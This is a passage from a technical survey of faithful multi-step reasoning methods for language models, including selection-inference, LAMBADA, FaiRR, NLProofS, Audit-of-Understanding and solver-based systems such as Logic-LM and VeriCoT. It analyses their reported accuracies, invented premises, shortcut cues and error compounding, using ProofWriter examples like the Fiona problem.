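The appendix shows the ten ProofWriter traces with the highest scores and the five with the lowest. The value function gave each of the top ten a probability of about 99.99% or higher of being correct, yet three of them contain an invalid step. In one, the rule is that if something is green and needs the mouse, then the mouse eats the cow. The system selected the facts that the dog is green and that the bald eagle needs the mouse, and concluded that the mouse eats the cow, but the rule requires one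 animal to meet both conditions. The other two invalid traces contain the same error, and all three end in the correct answer.

At the other end of the ranking, four of the five lowest-scoring traces match the reference proof step for step, yet the value function gave each of them a probability below 1 in 20,000. All four end with a statement about an animal and itself, such as "the cow likes the cow", which the value function may have treated as a mistake. The fifth does contain an error. The system used a rule about people who are red and kind to conclude that Gary is smart, but it had selected "Gary is kind" twice and nothing about him being red. These extreme cases show that a very high score doesn't guarantee validity, but not how often the value function was wrong overall.

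### Where the accuracy came from

Creswell and Shanahan compared their system with three others, all built on models of the same size:

- **Proof + Answer** writes a whole proof and then the answer.
- **EntailmentWriter + Answer** extends a model by Dalvi and colleagues, which writes proofs using sentence labels, so that it also gives an answer.
- **Proof Only** writes just the proof, and the halter answers from it. It can also use the same kind of search as selection-inference.

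"Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models" tests the systems on ProofWriter problems that need one, two, three or five steps, and on EntailmentBankQA, its conversion of EntailmentBank into questions with four options. In EntailmentBankQA, Task 1 supplies only the relevant facts, and Task 2 adds irrelevant ones. An answer of "Unknown" counts as wrong.

| System | ProofWriter | EntailmentBankQA Task 1 | EntailmentBankQA Task 2 |
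|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 53.5% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Proof + Answer | 65.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| Proof Only, no search | 79.9% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| Selection-inference, no search | 78.3% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| Proof Only, with search | 85.4% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection-inference, with search | 88.1% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

The paper claims that selection-inference outperforms the baselines, and this is true for the two that write their own answers. The results are mixed against Proof Only, the baseline that isolates the effect of dividing each step between two models. Without search, selection-inference was less accurate than Proof Only on all three sets, by 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points. With search, it was 2.7 points more accurate on ProofWriter, equally accurate on Task 1, and 3.3 points less accurate on Task 2.

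Search made a larger difference. It raised selection-inference by 9.8 points on ProofWriter, 10.8 on Task 1 and 17 on Task 2, and also improved Proof Only on every set. The gains were largest on ProofWriter's five-step problems, where selection-inference rose from 38.4% to 63.4% and Proof Only from 44.6% to 56.8%. A value function trained on EntailmentBank worked almost as well on ProofWriter as one trained on ProofWriter (88.0% compared with 88.1%), so what it learned carried over to another dataset.

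Some of these scores are misleadingly low because they count "Unknown" as wrong. On the five-step problems without search, selection-inference scored below the 50% expected from guessing, while Proof + Answer scored 60.4%. But selection-inference was almost always right when it gave an answer, so nearly all the problems it got wrong must have been abstentions. Guessing at random on those problems would have raised its score to about 69%.

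Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, argue that this kind of beam search may discard a step whose usefulness becomes clear only later, because it ranks only the steps taken so far. Their system, FAME, tries out possible continuations and judges a step partly by the quality of the proofs it leads to. They report that it outperformed earlier systems of this kind, including selection-inference, by a large margin on EntailmentBankQA. Better planning may not explain the whole gain, because FAME also turns each possible answer into a statement to prove, which gives the search a definite target, and it can retrieve new facts during the search.

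### How many facts the systems invented

Selection-inference did much better than Proof Only at keeping to the supplied facts. Creswell and Shanahan counted the EntailmentBankQA problems on which each system used a fact that was not in the context:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference, with or without search | 1% | 0% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 3% | 0% |
| Proof + Answer | 10% | 60% |
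| Proof Only, no search | 15% | 23% |
| Proof Only, with search | 18% | 40% |

The paper attributes the remaining 1% to malformed output from the selection model, which a program could filter out. So the system does prevent invented premises, at least on these problems.

The sentence labels seem to prevent invented premises more than the division into two calls does. EntailmentWriter also refers to sentences by label, and it invented almost no premises even though it writes the whole proof in one pass. Keeping the question from the inference model addresses a different fault, which is drawing conclusions that help with the answer but do not follow from the premises. EntailmentWriter has access to the question while it writes its conclusions, and it often made this error on ProofWriter. In one printed trace, it selected the fact that the cow chases the mouse and the rule that whatever chases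 the mouse is big. It then concluded that the cow chases the cow, which a later step needed.

The advantage also depends on the dataset. On ProofWriter, even the systems that were free to invent facts did so on no more than 4% of problems at any depth, and usually on 1% or fewer. ProofWriter's facts are about arbitrary animals and people, so a model has little outside knowledge to add. EntailmentBank's questions are about science, and a model may know many relevant facts that the context omits. Some of the invented facts may well have been true, but a trace that uses them is no longer based only on the context, and a reader can't check them against it.

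Search made this problem worse for Proof Only. On Task 2, it raised accuracy from 60.3% to 76.2% but also raised the share of problems with invented facts from 23% to 40%. The value function's training probably explains this. Its negative examples always substitute another statement from the context, so it was never specifically trained to penalize invented premises. Proof Only scored 3.3 points higher than selection-inference on Task 2, but the invented facts are a serious drawback for anyone who wants to check its reasoning.

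These counts cover only premises, so they miss material that first appears in a conclusion. In one Task 2 trace about fanning a fire, the inference model concluded that fanning increases the amount of burning woodchips. The original context didn't mention woodchips, but this conclusion was added to it, and the selection model then legitimately chose it as a premise.

Creswell and Shanahan also measured how closely each trace matched the reference proof. On ProofWriter, selection-inference matched the premises and complete steps best, while Proof + Answer and EntailmentWriter matched the conclusions best. The two baselines thus often wrote the right conclusion with the wrong premises. The comparison excludes problems that a system left unanswered, which favours systems that can abstain, but it ignores the order of the steps, which favours systems that state a conclusion before deriving it.

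### Answering from the wrong context

If a system answers by reasoning over the context, it should fail when the context is wrong. Creswell and Shanahan tested this on Task 1 by replacing each context with one from another problem. Selection-inference, without search, answered 9.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.0% for Proof + Answer and 23.0% for EntailmentWriter. They conclude that almost half the baselines' usual accuracy could come from "cheating" or chance.

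Guessing could explain most of this result. Random guesses among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the baselines scored about as expected for systems that lacked the relevant facts but had to choose an answer. The test offers little evidence that their answers came from prior knowledge. Selection-inference could score below 25% because it could return "Unknown". If it guessed whenever it answered, a score of 9.4% would mean that it answered about 38% of the questions, even though the facts provided were irrelevant. Its low score is an advantage for users who prefer no answer to a baseless one, but the halter contributed at least as much to that score as the reasoning steps did.

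### Answering from rules without facts

For ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan kept the rules needed to solve each problem and removed the facts. No valid trace can then reach an answer, because no rule's conditions can be shown to hold.

| System | Complete context | Rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference, no search | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof + Answer | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 53.5% | 53.4% |

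Creswell and Shanahan conclude that only selection-inference reliably uses its reasoning trace. Its drop of almost 49 points does show that it relied on the facts much more than the baselines did. EntailmentWriter's result is less informative because its accuracy was barely above chance even with the complete context, so it had almost no room to fall.

However, the 29.5% needs explaining. The paper reports that selection-inference returned "Unknown", the right response, in 69.7% of cases. It gave an answer in the other 30.3%, and 29.5 of those 30.3 percentage points were correct. That is about 97% accuracy on problems for which it could not have had a valid argument, compared with about 50% for guessing.

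It must have been possible to guess the answers from the rules alone. One problem from the appendix has the rule that if someone eats the bald eagle, the bald eagle is not kind. The cat eats the bald eagle, and the question is whether the bald eagle is not kind. Without the fact about the cat, the answer no longer follows, but the rule still contains the words "the bald eagle is not kind", so a system that ignored the rule's condition would answer correctly.

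Other rules reveal slightly less. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) divides the rules in RuleTaker, the dataset that ProofWriter extends, into grounded and quantified ones. A grounded rule, such as "if Bob is young then Bob is nice", contains a complete conclusion. A quantified rule, such as "nice people are cold", lacks only the name. If the context contains only the rules needed for the proof, one of them must support either the statement in the question or its negation, so matching the wording is enough to find the answer.

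Kazemi and colleagues found independent evidence of such clues in ProofWriter problems with the "unknown" items removed. In 9.2% of the problems that needed at least one step, the statement in the question was identical to the conclusion of a rule, and 98.9% of those statements were true.

Their observation that statements containing "not" are mostly false also undermines the reason for letting the ProofWriter halter see the question. Pairing each statement with its negation makes true and false answers equally common, but the wording can still predict the answer. For example, if the context implies that the mouse is green, "The mouse is green" is true and "The mouse is not green" is false. If most provable facts are positive like this one, a model that sees only the question can do much better than 50% by answering "False" whenever the question contains "not".

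Selection-inference could have got its answers in two ways. The inference model may have stated a rule's conclusion without its conditions, leaving the halter to compare that conclusion with the question. The answer would then depend on the trace, but the trace would be invalid. This happened in the paper's examples, with the eagle called "not round" in the training example and with Gary called smart. Alternatively, the halter may have picked up clues from the question regardless of the inference, in which case the answer would bypass the trace. Creswell and Shanahan print no traces from this test, and removing facts from the context cannot distinguish the two possibilities, though editing the written inference could.

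Although the system could select only statements from the context, the rules were enough to lead it to unsupported answers without any invented premise.

Selection-inference's ability to abstain also exaggerates its contrast with the baselines. If each "Unknown" were replaced with a random guess between the two answers, it would have scored about 64% on the rules alone, slightly more than Proof + Answer, so it benefited from the leak at least as much as that baseline did. The same adjustment gives about 89% with the complete context, assuming that nearly all its errors there were abstentions. Removing the facts then lowers its score by about 25 points instead of 49. This is still far more than the 4 points that Proof + Answer lost, so the facts clearly mattered.

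Kazemi and colleagues claim that modular systems such as selection-inference cannot exploit misleading correlations between a problem and its answer, because the separate modules don't respond to them. The rules-only result contradicts this claim for the version of selection-inference with a halter. The inference model doesn't receive the question, which removes one shortcut, but the selection model and the ProofWriter halter both do. The inference model can also produce the right words from a rule without checking that the rule's conditions are met.

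## Which errors can still enter the trace?

Selection-inference takes every premise from the context or from an earlier inference. This makes the reasoning trustworthy only if the model picks the relevant premises, its conclusions follow from them, and the context is true and complete. Any of these conditions can fail in the Fiona problem, whose context has one fact, that Fiona is red, and three rules: red people are nice, nice people are kind, and people who are both kind and red are white. The trace stays connected in every failure described below.

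### Choosing the wrong premises

Suppose the model selects "Nice people are kind" and "Fiona is red" at step 1. Nothing new follows from these statements, but the inference call still has to write something. Creswell and Shanahan warn that the model may draw a nonsensical conclusion from unrelated statements. Here it might well write "Fiona is kind". The full context implies this, so the trace could still reach the correct answer despite the invalid step, and a reader who checked only the answer would not notice the error.

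The selection call receives the question, so the model can pick premises that suit a particular answer. In strict deduction from a consistent context, however, this cannot produce a valid argument for a wrong answer, because adding the omitted premises would not make a valid argument invalid. A model biased towards the wrong answer "Fiona is not white" could only use up its steps without proving it or draw an invalid conclusion, which a reader could catch.

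That protection disappears when one statement can override another. Suppose the first rule said only that red people are usually nice, and the context added that Fiona's neighbours find her rude. The model could select the rule and the fact that Fiona is red, leave out the neighbours, and reasonably conclude that she is nice. The same can happen in bAbI's location problems. In one of Creswell and colleagues' prompt examples, John goes to the bedroom and later to the garden. If a model selected only the first fact, "John is in the bedroom" would seem to follow. To find such an error, a reader has to search the context for what the selection omitted.

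### Reasoning backwards from the goal

Selection-inference reasons forwards, from the facts and rules towards an answer. Many statements may follow at each step, and most of them may be useless. Backward reasoning starts from the statement in question, looks for rules that could establish it, and then looks for facts that satisfy those rules. LAMBADA, the system that Kazemi and colleagues compared with selection-inference, works in this way. It uses four kinds of prompt, and on the Fiona problem it would proceed as follows:

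1. **Fact check.** The goal is "Fiona is not white". The model looks for a fact that proves or refutes it and finds none.
2. **Rule selection.** The model identifies what each rule concludes and picks the rules whose conclusions match the goal, ignoring any "not". Only "Kind and red people are white" qualifies.
3. **Goal decomposition.** The model turns the conditions of that rule into two smaller goals, "Fiona is kind" and "Fiona is red".
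4. **Repetition.** A program applies the same procedure to each smaller goal. "Fiona is kind" leads to "Fiona is nice", which leads to "Fiona is red", which is a fact.
5. **Sign agreement.** The rule concludes that Fiona is white and the goal says that she is not, so the program returns "disproved".

If no rule succeeds within a fixed depth, the program returns "unknown". This gives the search a stopping point, which the original selection-inference lacked.

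Working backwards also makes a bad choice easier to recover from. In the problem about Anne, LAMBADA might also start with "Cold, red people are white", but after failing to prove that Anne is red, it would move on to the next rule.

Kazemi and colleagues also examined where forward reasoning goes wrong, using five-step PrOntoQA problems on which selection-inference had missed an existing proof. They checked whether each inference belonged to that proof and found that later inferences did so less often than earlier ones. They attribute this to the growing context, which gives the model more combinations to search. But each step adds only one statement to the context, so earlier mistakes may matter more, because they leave later steps without the premises they need. The measurement covers only failed runs, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

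When PaLM wrote backward proofs in a single pass, its answers were about as accurate as with forward proofs, but the backward proofs were substantially worse. LAMBADA's advantage therefore seems to depend on carrying out the steps in separate calls.

Rule selection was the least accurate of LAMBADA's four parts, followed by goal decomposition. If the model turned "kind and red" into the single goal "kind", the program would accept that any kind person is white. The program also tries shorter rules first and stops at the first one that succeeds. If the context also contained a longer rule implying that Fiona is not white, the program would never reach it. Its answer can therefore depend on the length of the rules when the context is contradictory.

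LAMBADA is also narrower than selection-inference because it needs a definite statement to prove or refute. Kazemi and colleagues give "What color is Fiona?" as an example of a question it cannot handle.

LAMBADA's lead over selection-inference and chain-of-thought is a historical result, since all three ran on PaLM, a 2022 model. With the smaller 62-billion-parameter PaLM, LAMBADA's fact checking and rule selection became much less accurate, and with 8 billion parameters some of its parts were close to random guessing. Kazemi and colleagues expected stronger models to need the reasoning divided less finely. If they were right, LAMBADA's advantage over chain-of-thought may be much smaller for current models.

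### Choosing the rule before the facts

Selection can also improve without a change of direction. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022), published two months before the selection-inference preprint, splits selection between two models. The first receives the statement in question and all the facts and rules, and either picks one rule or stops. The second receives the statement, the chosen rule and the facts, and labels each fact as needed or not. At step 3 of the Fiona problem, the first model would pick "Kind and red people are white", and the second would then look for facts about being kind and being red. A third model receives only the chosen rule and facts and writes the conclusion.

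Sanyal and colleagues compared FaiRR with the version of ProofWriter that derives every conclusion it can. Almost everything FaiRR derived belonged to the required proof, whereas ProofWriter also derived many irrelevant statements. But FaiRR missed about 5% of the necessary conclusions on the deepest problems. It was 3.5 times as fast as ProofWriter, even though its three models run one after another.

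On ordinary test problems with up to three steps, FaiRR and ProofWriter were almost equally accurate, at 99.2% and 99.8%. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the names in the problems with names absent from the training data, FaiRR scored 96.8% and ProofWriter 89.6%. The gap was wider on three-step problems, at 89.8% against 72.7%. When they replaced adjectives such as "blue" instead, ProofWriter stayed slightly ahead, at 97.8% against 96.7%. So FaiRR depended less on familiar names, but there is no sign that it depended less on familiar vocabulary in general.

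Sanyal and colleagues then read 50 of each system's errors. In 80% of FaiRR's errors, the system had stopped too early, and in the other 20% it had drawn a wrong conclusion from the premises it had selected. Stopping early is less harmful because it leads to an answer of "unknown" and adds nothing false to the trace. The wrong conclusions are more worrying because the model drew them even though it had received only the selected rule and facts.

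### Conclusions that do not follow

An inference model can use a premise without writing it down. Suppose it receives "Kind and red people are white", "Fiona is nice" and "Fiona is red", and concludes that Fiona is white. It has used the unstated premise that nice people are kind, a natural assumption in ordinary English. The context happens to contain that rule, but the selection did not. Restricting selection to the context keeps invented premises out of the written selection, but the model can still rely on one when it draws the conclusion.

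Giving the inference model fewer statements reduces the opportunities for error. In one test by Sanyal and colleagues, ProofWriter received the rule that blue people are quiet and the fact that Chris is blue, and correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they added the fact that Steve is blue, it concluded that Dave is quiet and cited the rule and the fact about Chris as its proof. The problem doesn't mention Dave, but the name occurs in the ProofWriter dataset, so the model had probably picked it up in training.

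A model can also misapply a rule it has been given. Kazemi and colleagues show a chain in which PaLM had the fact that Charlie was green and the rule that anything green and nice is white. It concluded that Charlie was white without first establishing that he was nice, then concluded that he was nice. The final answer was correct only because Charlie was also young, and a different rule made young, green things nice. PaLM wrote this chain in one pass, but a separate inference call could make the same mistake, and the fine-tuned selection-inference system made similar ones.

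Once a false conclusion is in the context, later steps can build on it. Suppose the Fiona problem had one more rule, that people who are not nice are not white. At step 1, the model selects the right premises but wrongly concludes that Fiona is not nice. At step 2, it combines this with the new rule and concludes that she is not white. Step 2 is an accumulation error, meaning a step that follows correctly from its premises when at least one of them is wrong. The false premise would pass a test for connectedness because it is the conclusion of an earlier step.

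### How errors add up

If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a trace of n steps is error-free with probability pⁿ. With five steps at 95% each, 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so almost a quarter of traces contain an error. If each of the five steps consists of a selection and an inference that each succeed 95% of the time, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 of traces are error-free. For 95% of five-step traces to be error-free, each step would have to be correct about 99% of the time.

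In practice, accuracy varies from step to step, as it did in Creswell and Shanahan's fine-tuned system. Without search, the system answered 98.3% of one-step ProofWriter problems correctly. The middle column below shows what its accuracy would be if every step succeeded that often.

| Steps needed | Expected from the one-step result | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 94.1% |
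| 3 | 95.0% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 38.4% |

Accuracy fell much faster than simple compounding predicts, so the steps in long problems must have been harder than the steps in short ones. The decline mainly reflects proofs the system did not find, because accuracy was scored on answers and most of the failures were answers of "Unknown". It does not mean that 60% of the five-step traces contained false statements.

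The formula also treats all errors the same, even though a true but useless inference wastes only one step, while a false one can make later steps wrong too.

### Checking each conclusion

*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) describes NLProofS, a system with the kind of verifier that Creswell and colleagues suggested. Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid a dilemma over whether the model that draws conclusions should see the statement it is trying to prove. Without the statement, the model tends to draw valid conclusions that don't help the proof, but if it sees the statement, it may write whatever helps the proof, even if that is invalid.

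One of their examples shows the second fault. EntailmentWriter had to prove that the next new moon will occur on June 30. It selected the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days, and concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2. Neither premise mentions June, but June 2 is 28 days before June 30, so the model had evidently worked back from the statement it had to prove.

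NLProofS gives the statement to the model that writes the steps. A separate verifier then receives only the premises and conclusion of each step, and scores from 0 to 1 how likely the conclusion is to follow. Yang and colleagues trained the verifier on correct steps from reference proofs and incorrect steps that a program generated. The system averages the verifier's score with the probability that the writing model assigned to the step.

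To score a whole proof, the system gives every statement in the context a score of 1. A conclusion u drawn from premises v₁, …, vₖ then gets

score(u) = min(score of the step, score(v₁), …, score(vₖ))

A proof therefore scores no higher than its weakest step. If the step to "Fiona is kind" scores 0.4, then "Fiona is white", which depends on it, cannot score more than 0.4, even if the last step is perfect. This limits the accumulation of errors, provided that the verifier gives the original mistake a low score. If the system later finds a better argument for "Fiona is kind", it replaces the old argument and updates every score that depends on that conclusion.

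A proof's score is not the probability that the whole proof is correct. Five steps that each score 0.95 give a proof score of 0.95, but if the scores were independent probabilities, the chance that all five steps are right would be 0.77.

A good verifier could greatly reduce the compounding of errors. Suppose each inference is right 95% of the time, and a verifier accepts every correct inference and rejects four out of five false ones. If the system tries again after each rejection and each attempt is independent, about 1% of the accepted inferences will be false. About 95% of five-step traces would then contain no false inferences, compared with 77% without the verifier. Real models often repeat the same mistake, and verifiers sometimes reject correct steps, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

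On EntailmentBank problems with irrelevant facts added, NLProofS reproduced the whole reference proof in 33.3% of cases, compared with 27.7% for the best earlier system, MetGen, and 20.9% for EntailmentWriter. These figures understate how many proofs were valid, because a valid proof that differs from the reference counts as wrong.

The verifier accounts for little of this gain. Yang and colleagues tested versions of their system with parts removed. Writing the proof in one pass gave 27.1%, and writing it step by step, without search, gave 31.8%. Adding the full search without the verifier's scores gave 31.9%. Including the scores raised this to 33.3%, a gain no larger than the typical variation between runs.

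The verifier mattered far more on RuleTaker, where the system answered 99.3% of problems correctly with the verifier's scores and 67.0% without them. Yang and colleagues say the difference arises because every EntailmentBank statement has a proof, whereas RuleTaker includes statements that cannot be proved. The verifier helped mainly by detecting bad proofs, since a model trained only on good proofs may be equally confident in both.

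A verifier also cannot approve a step that has not been proposed. In another test on EntailmentBank, Yang and colleagues altered the verifier so that it always gave the highest score to steps from the reference proof. This raised the share of correct proofs by only 0.8 percentage points. When they instead always included the correct next steps among the candidates, the share rose by 29.2 points. Finding a useful step was still the main difficulty, as it was for selection-inference.

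### A false or incomplete context

None of these methods protects against a false context. If the context contained the false statement that Fiona is red, LAMBADA would treat it as a fact, and NLProofS would give it a score of 1. The trace does show which statements the answer rests on, so a reader can see which ones to check against other sources.

A system can sometimes detect that its context is incomplete. If the rule "Nice people are kind" is missing, for example, the context no longer determines whether Fiona is white. The original selection-inference would still run for its fixed number of steps and might make an unsupported inference in place of the missing rule. LAMBADA should return "unknown", because no rule leads to the conclusion that anyone is kind.

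Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025), in *Audit-of-Understanding*, propose a method that also names what is missing. It uses three prompts:

1. **Assume.** The model lists the facts and assumptions needed to answer the question, without answering it.
2. **Audit.** The model labels each item as supported or missing, using only what the question says or clearly implies, and gives a short reason.
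3. **Solve.** The model answers using only the supported items. If something essential is missing, it gives a conditional answer or explains why it cannot give an exact one.

For the incomplete Fiona problem, a good list would include "Nice people are kind", and the audit would mark it as missing. The model could then answer that Fiona is white if nice people are kind, but that the context does not establish whether they are. Selection-inference cannot produce this answer because it can choose only from statements that are present. Audit-of-Understanding lets the model propose premises freely and then tries to remove those without support.

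Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that if the audit is perfect, the answer depends on no unsupported assumption from the list. The proof is short because they define the answer as depending only on the question and the supported items. Their prompts do not enforce this definition, because the final prompt also includes the missing items, with labels, and only instructs the model not to use them. Selection-inference, by contrast, withholds unselected context from the inference call. The guarantee also covers only listed assumptions, so a model could rely on an unlisted one without violating it.

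They also derive a limit on the harm that an imperfect audit can do. An audit can wrongly accept unsupported assumptions or wrongly reject supported ones. For the second kind of mistake, the expected loss increases by at most

α × Δ × k

where α is the rate of wrongful rejection, Δ is the greatest loss from doing without one premise, and k is the average number of premises that the answer needs. If an answer needs five premises, the audit wrongly rejects 5% of them, and losing any one ruins the answer (Δ = 1), the limit is 0.05 × 1 × 5 = 0.25. This is close to the 23% of five-step traces that contain an error at 95% accuracy per step. An audit therefore has a compounding problem of its own.

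The experiments tested three small models, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5 Mini, on three sets of math word problems. With Mistral, Audit-of-Understanding scored 48% on GSM8K, 64% on MultiArith and 74% on SVAMP, which was 4 to 8 points better than ordinary chain-of-thought. The largest gain that Abdaljalil and colleagues report, 45 points on MultiArith, is over self-consistency, which samples 20 chains and takes the most common answer. Self-consistency was a weak baseline here because it often did worse than a single chain. With DeepSeek, Audit-of-Understanding scored 90% on GSM8K but only 52% on MultiArith, which is odd because GSM8K is usually harder. With Phi-3.5, the gains were marginal.

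Abdaljalil and colleagues claim that the method also improves faithfulness, but they report only answer accuracy. The word problems are also a poor test of an audit, since they normally supply all the necessary information. A better test would remove a necessary fact from each problem, then count how often the model identified the gap and how often it wrongly reported one in the complete version.

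## Can a logic solver draw the inferences instead?

A language model can translate a problem into a formal language and leave the deduction to a program called a logic solver. Because the solver applies fixed rules, it cannot overlook a condition or rely on an unstated assumption, as an inference model can. But it receives only the translation, so any mistake in the translation carries over into the answer.

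### The Fiona problem in symbols

First-order logic is a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. In the formulas below, ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then".

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fiona is red | Red(fiona) |
| Red people are nice | ∀x (Red(x) → Nice(x)) |
| Nice people are kind | ∀x (Nice(x) → Kind(x)) |
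| Kind and red people are white | ∀x (Kind(x) ∧ Red(x) → White(x)) |
| Statement to judge: Fiona is not white | ¬White(fiona) |

Many solvers work by looking for contradictions. A statement follows from the premises if adding its opposite to them produces a contradiction. To judge whether Fiona is not white, the solver runs two tests:

1. **Can it prove the statement?** The solver adds the opposite, White(fiona), to the four premises. This produces no contradiction, so the statement does not follow.
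2. **Can it refute the statement?** The solver adds ¬White(fiona) instead. The rules give Nice(fiona), then Kind(fiona), then White(fiona), which contradicts the added formula.

The solver therefore returns "false". Without the rule that nice people are kind, neither test would produce a contradiction, and the solver would return "unknown". It does not need a fixed number of steps or a trained halter to reach that result.

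### The first systems

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, January 2023) divides the work into translation and problem solving. A language model writes a chain that mixes English comments with code, and a program runs the code to get the answer. One example comes from CLUTRR, a collection of stories about families. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent turns up. The model writes down that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The program then applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

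With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, this method beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.3% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 58.9% on CLUTRR. Codex could often set up a calculation that it could not carry out. When it wrote the code but had to state the answer itself, its GSM8K accuracy fell by 50.8 points to about 21.5%, only slightly above the 19.6% it scored without a chain of thought.

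The exception was StrategyQA, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0%. It asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and many are hard because they require knowledge, which a solver cannot supply. Codex also made frequent syntax errors in Datalog, the logic programming language it had to use.

Lyu and colleagues call the chain faithful because running it produces the answer. This establishes process faithfulness only for the second stage, and they acknowledge that the translation remains opaque. The design does not guarantee context faithfulness either, since the model can write outside knowledge into the chain. In one case the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its chain stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Among chains that reached the correct answer, human raters judged only 66.7% fully correct on StrategyQA,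 compared with more than 90% on math word problems. The English comments also need not agree with the code, so someone who reads only the comments could approve an argument that the program never ran.

Four months later, *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to problems like Fiona's. The system translates the facts, rules and question without planning a solution, then sends them to one of four solvers, depending on the type of problem. If a translation doesn't run, the system can prompt the model to correct it using the solver's error message. If there is still no usable translation, the system uses chain-of-thought instead.

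These are the results for GPT-4 before any corrections. FOLIO consists of logic problems written by experts, LogicalDeduction problems involve working out the order of a set of objects, and AR-LSAT comes from the American law school admission test.

| Problems | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Logic-LM accuracy | Translations that ran | Accuracy when the translation ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
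| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored more than 15 points below chain-of-thought on PrOntoQA, contrary to the paper's claim that it outperforms chain-of-thought on every dataset. On AR-LSAT, two-thirds of the answers came from the chain-of-thought fallback. The solver helped most on long problems. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain-of-thought grew from 7.1% on problems that needed no reasoning steps to 39.4% on the deepest set.

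### Translations that run but are wrong

A solver rejects a badly formed formula, but it cannot detect a well-formed one that mistranslates the original sentence. "Kind and red people are white" could also mean that kind people are white and so are red people. A model that read it this way would write ∀x (Kind(x) ∨ Red(x) → White(x)), where ∨ means "or". The solver would accept this formula and still return the correct answer about Fiona, because she is red. But if the context described Ben as kind without giving his colour, the solver would conclude that he is white. Comparing the formula with the sentence is the only way to find the mistake.

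Pan and colleagues found errors of this kind. In one problem, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and put Dan ahead of Eve. In another, it translated the eastern wild turkey as WildTurkey(eastern), as though "eastern" were the name of a particular bird. That formula was valid on its own but did not connect properly with the others.

The Logic-LM results give a rough rate for such errors. Every PrOntoQA translation ran, but 16.8% of the answers were wrong, so unless the solver failed, the translations behind those answers were wrong. By the same reasoning, about 20% of the runnable translations were wrong on ProofWriter and FOLIO, 12% on LogicalDeduction and 40% on AR-LSAT. The true rates may be higher, because a wrong translation can still give the right answer, as it does for Fiona. Using error messages to correct the translations raised the share that ran on FOLIO from 79.9% to 85.8%, but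 the accuracy of those that ran fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%.

Models newer than GPT-4 still have difficulty with long problems. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 extract the stated relationships from CLUTRR stories, and a program then combined them using a table of rules. Accuracy was 92.9% for chains of two or three relationships and 69.5% for chains of eight to ten. Chen and Ma attribute the failures mainly to extraction errors, which accumulate as the stories get longer. But some of the failures may come from the stories themselves. As Lyu and colleagues point out, the grandmother of someone's child may be that person's mother or mother-in-law, so no fixed table can always give the expected answer.

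The program was still useful, since GPT-5.4 scored only 59.9% on the longest chains when it reasoned alone. The best result, 75.1%, came from letting the model write its own chain and using the program to correct individual steps. But this method's lead over full extraction was about as large as the variation between test runs.

A mistranslation can also make the premises contradict each other. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the solver could prove both that Fiona is white and that she is not. A system can detect this by trying to prove both statements, but not if it stops after the first successful proof.

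### Checking a chain one step at a time

*VeriCoT* leaves the reasoning in ordinary language and uses a solver to check it afterwards. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, begin with an empty set of established statements and put each step of a chain through the following procedure:

1. **Translate.** A language model turns the step into a formula, reusing symbols from earlier steps and declaring new ones where necessary. If repeated attempts fail, the system marks the step as untranslatable.
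2. **Test for contradiction.** If the established statements imply the opposite of the step, the system reports a contradiction.
3. **Test for entailment.** If the established statements imply the step, the system adds it to them and moves on.
4. **Propose premises.** If neither test succeeds, the model suggests supporting premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The system translates them and discards any that contradict the established statements. If the remaining premises are enough to prove the step, it adds them and the step to the established statements. Otherwise it marks the step as ungrounded.
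5. **Judge the premises.** In an optional further check, a language model judges whether the text supports the premises attributed to it and whether the commonsense premises are acceptable.

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. A document states that children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

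| Step in the chain | Premise that the system adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
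| Charlie qualifies | None, because the step follows from the earlier ones | – |

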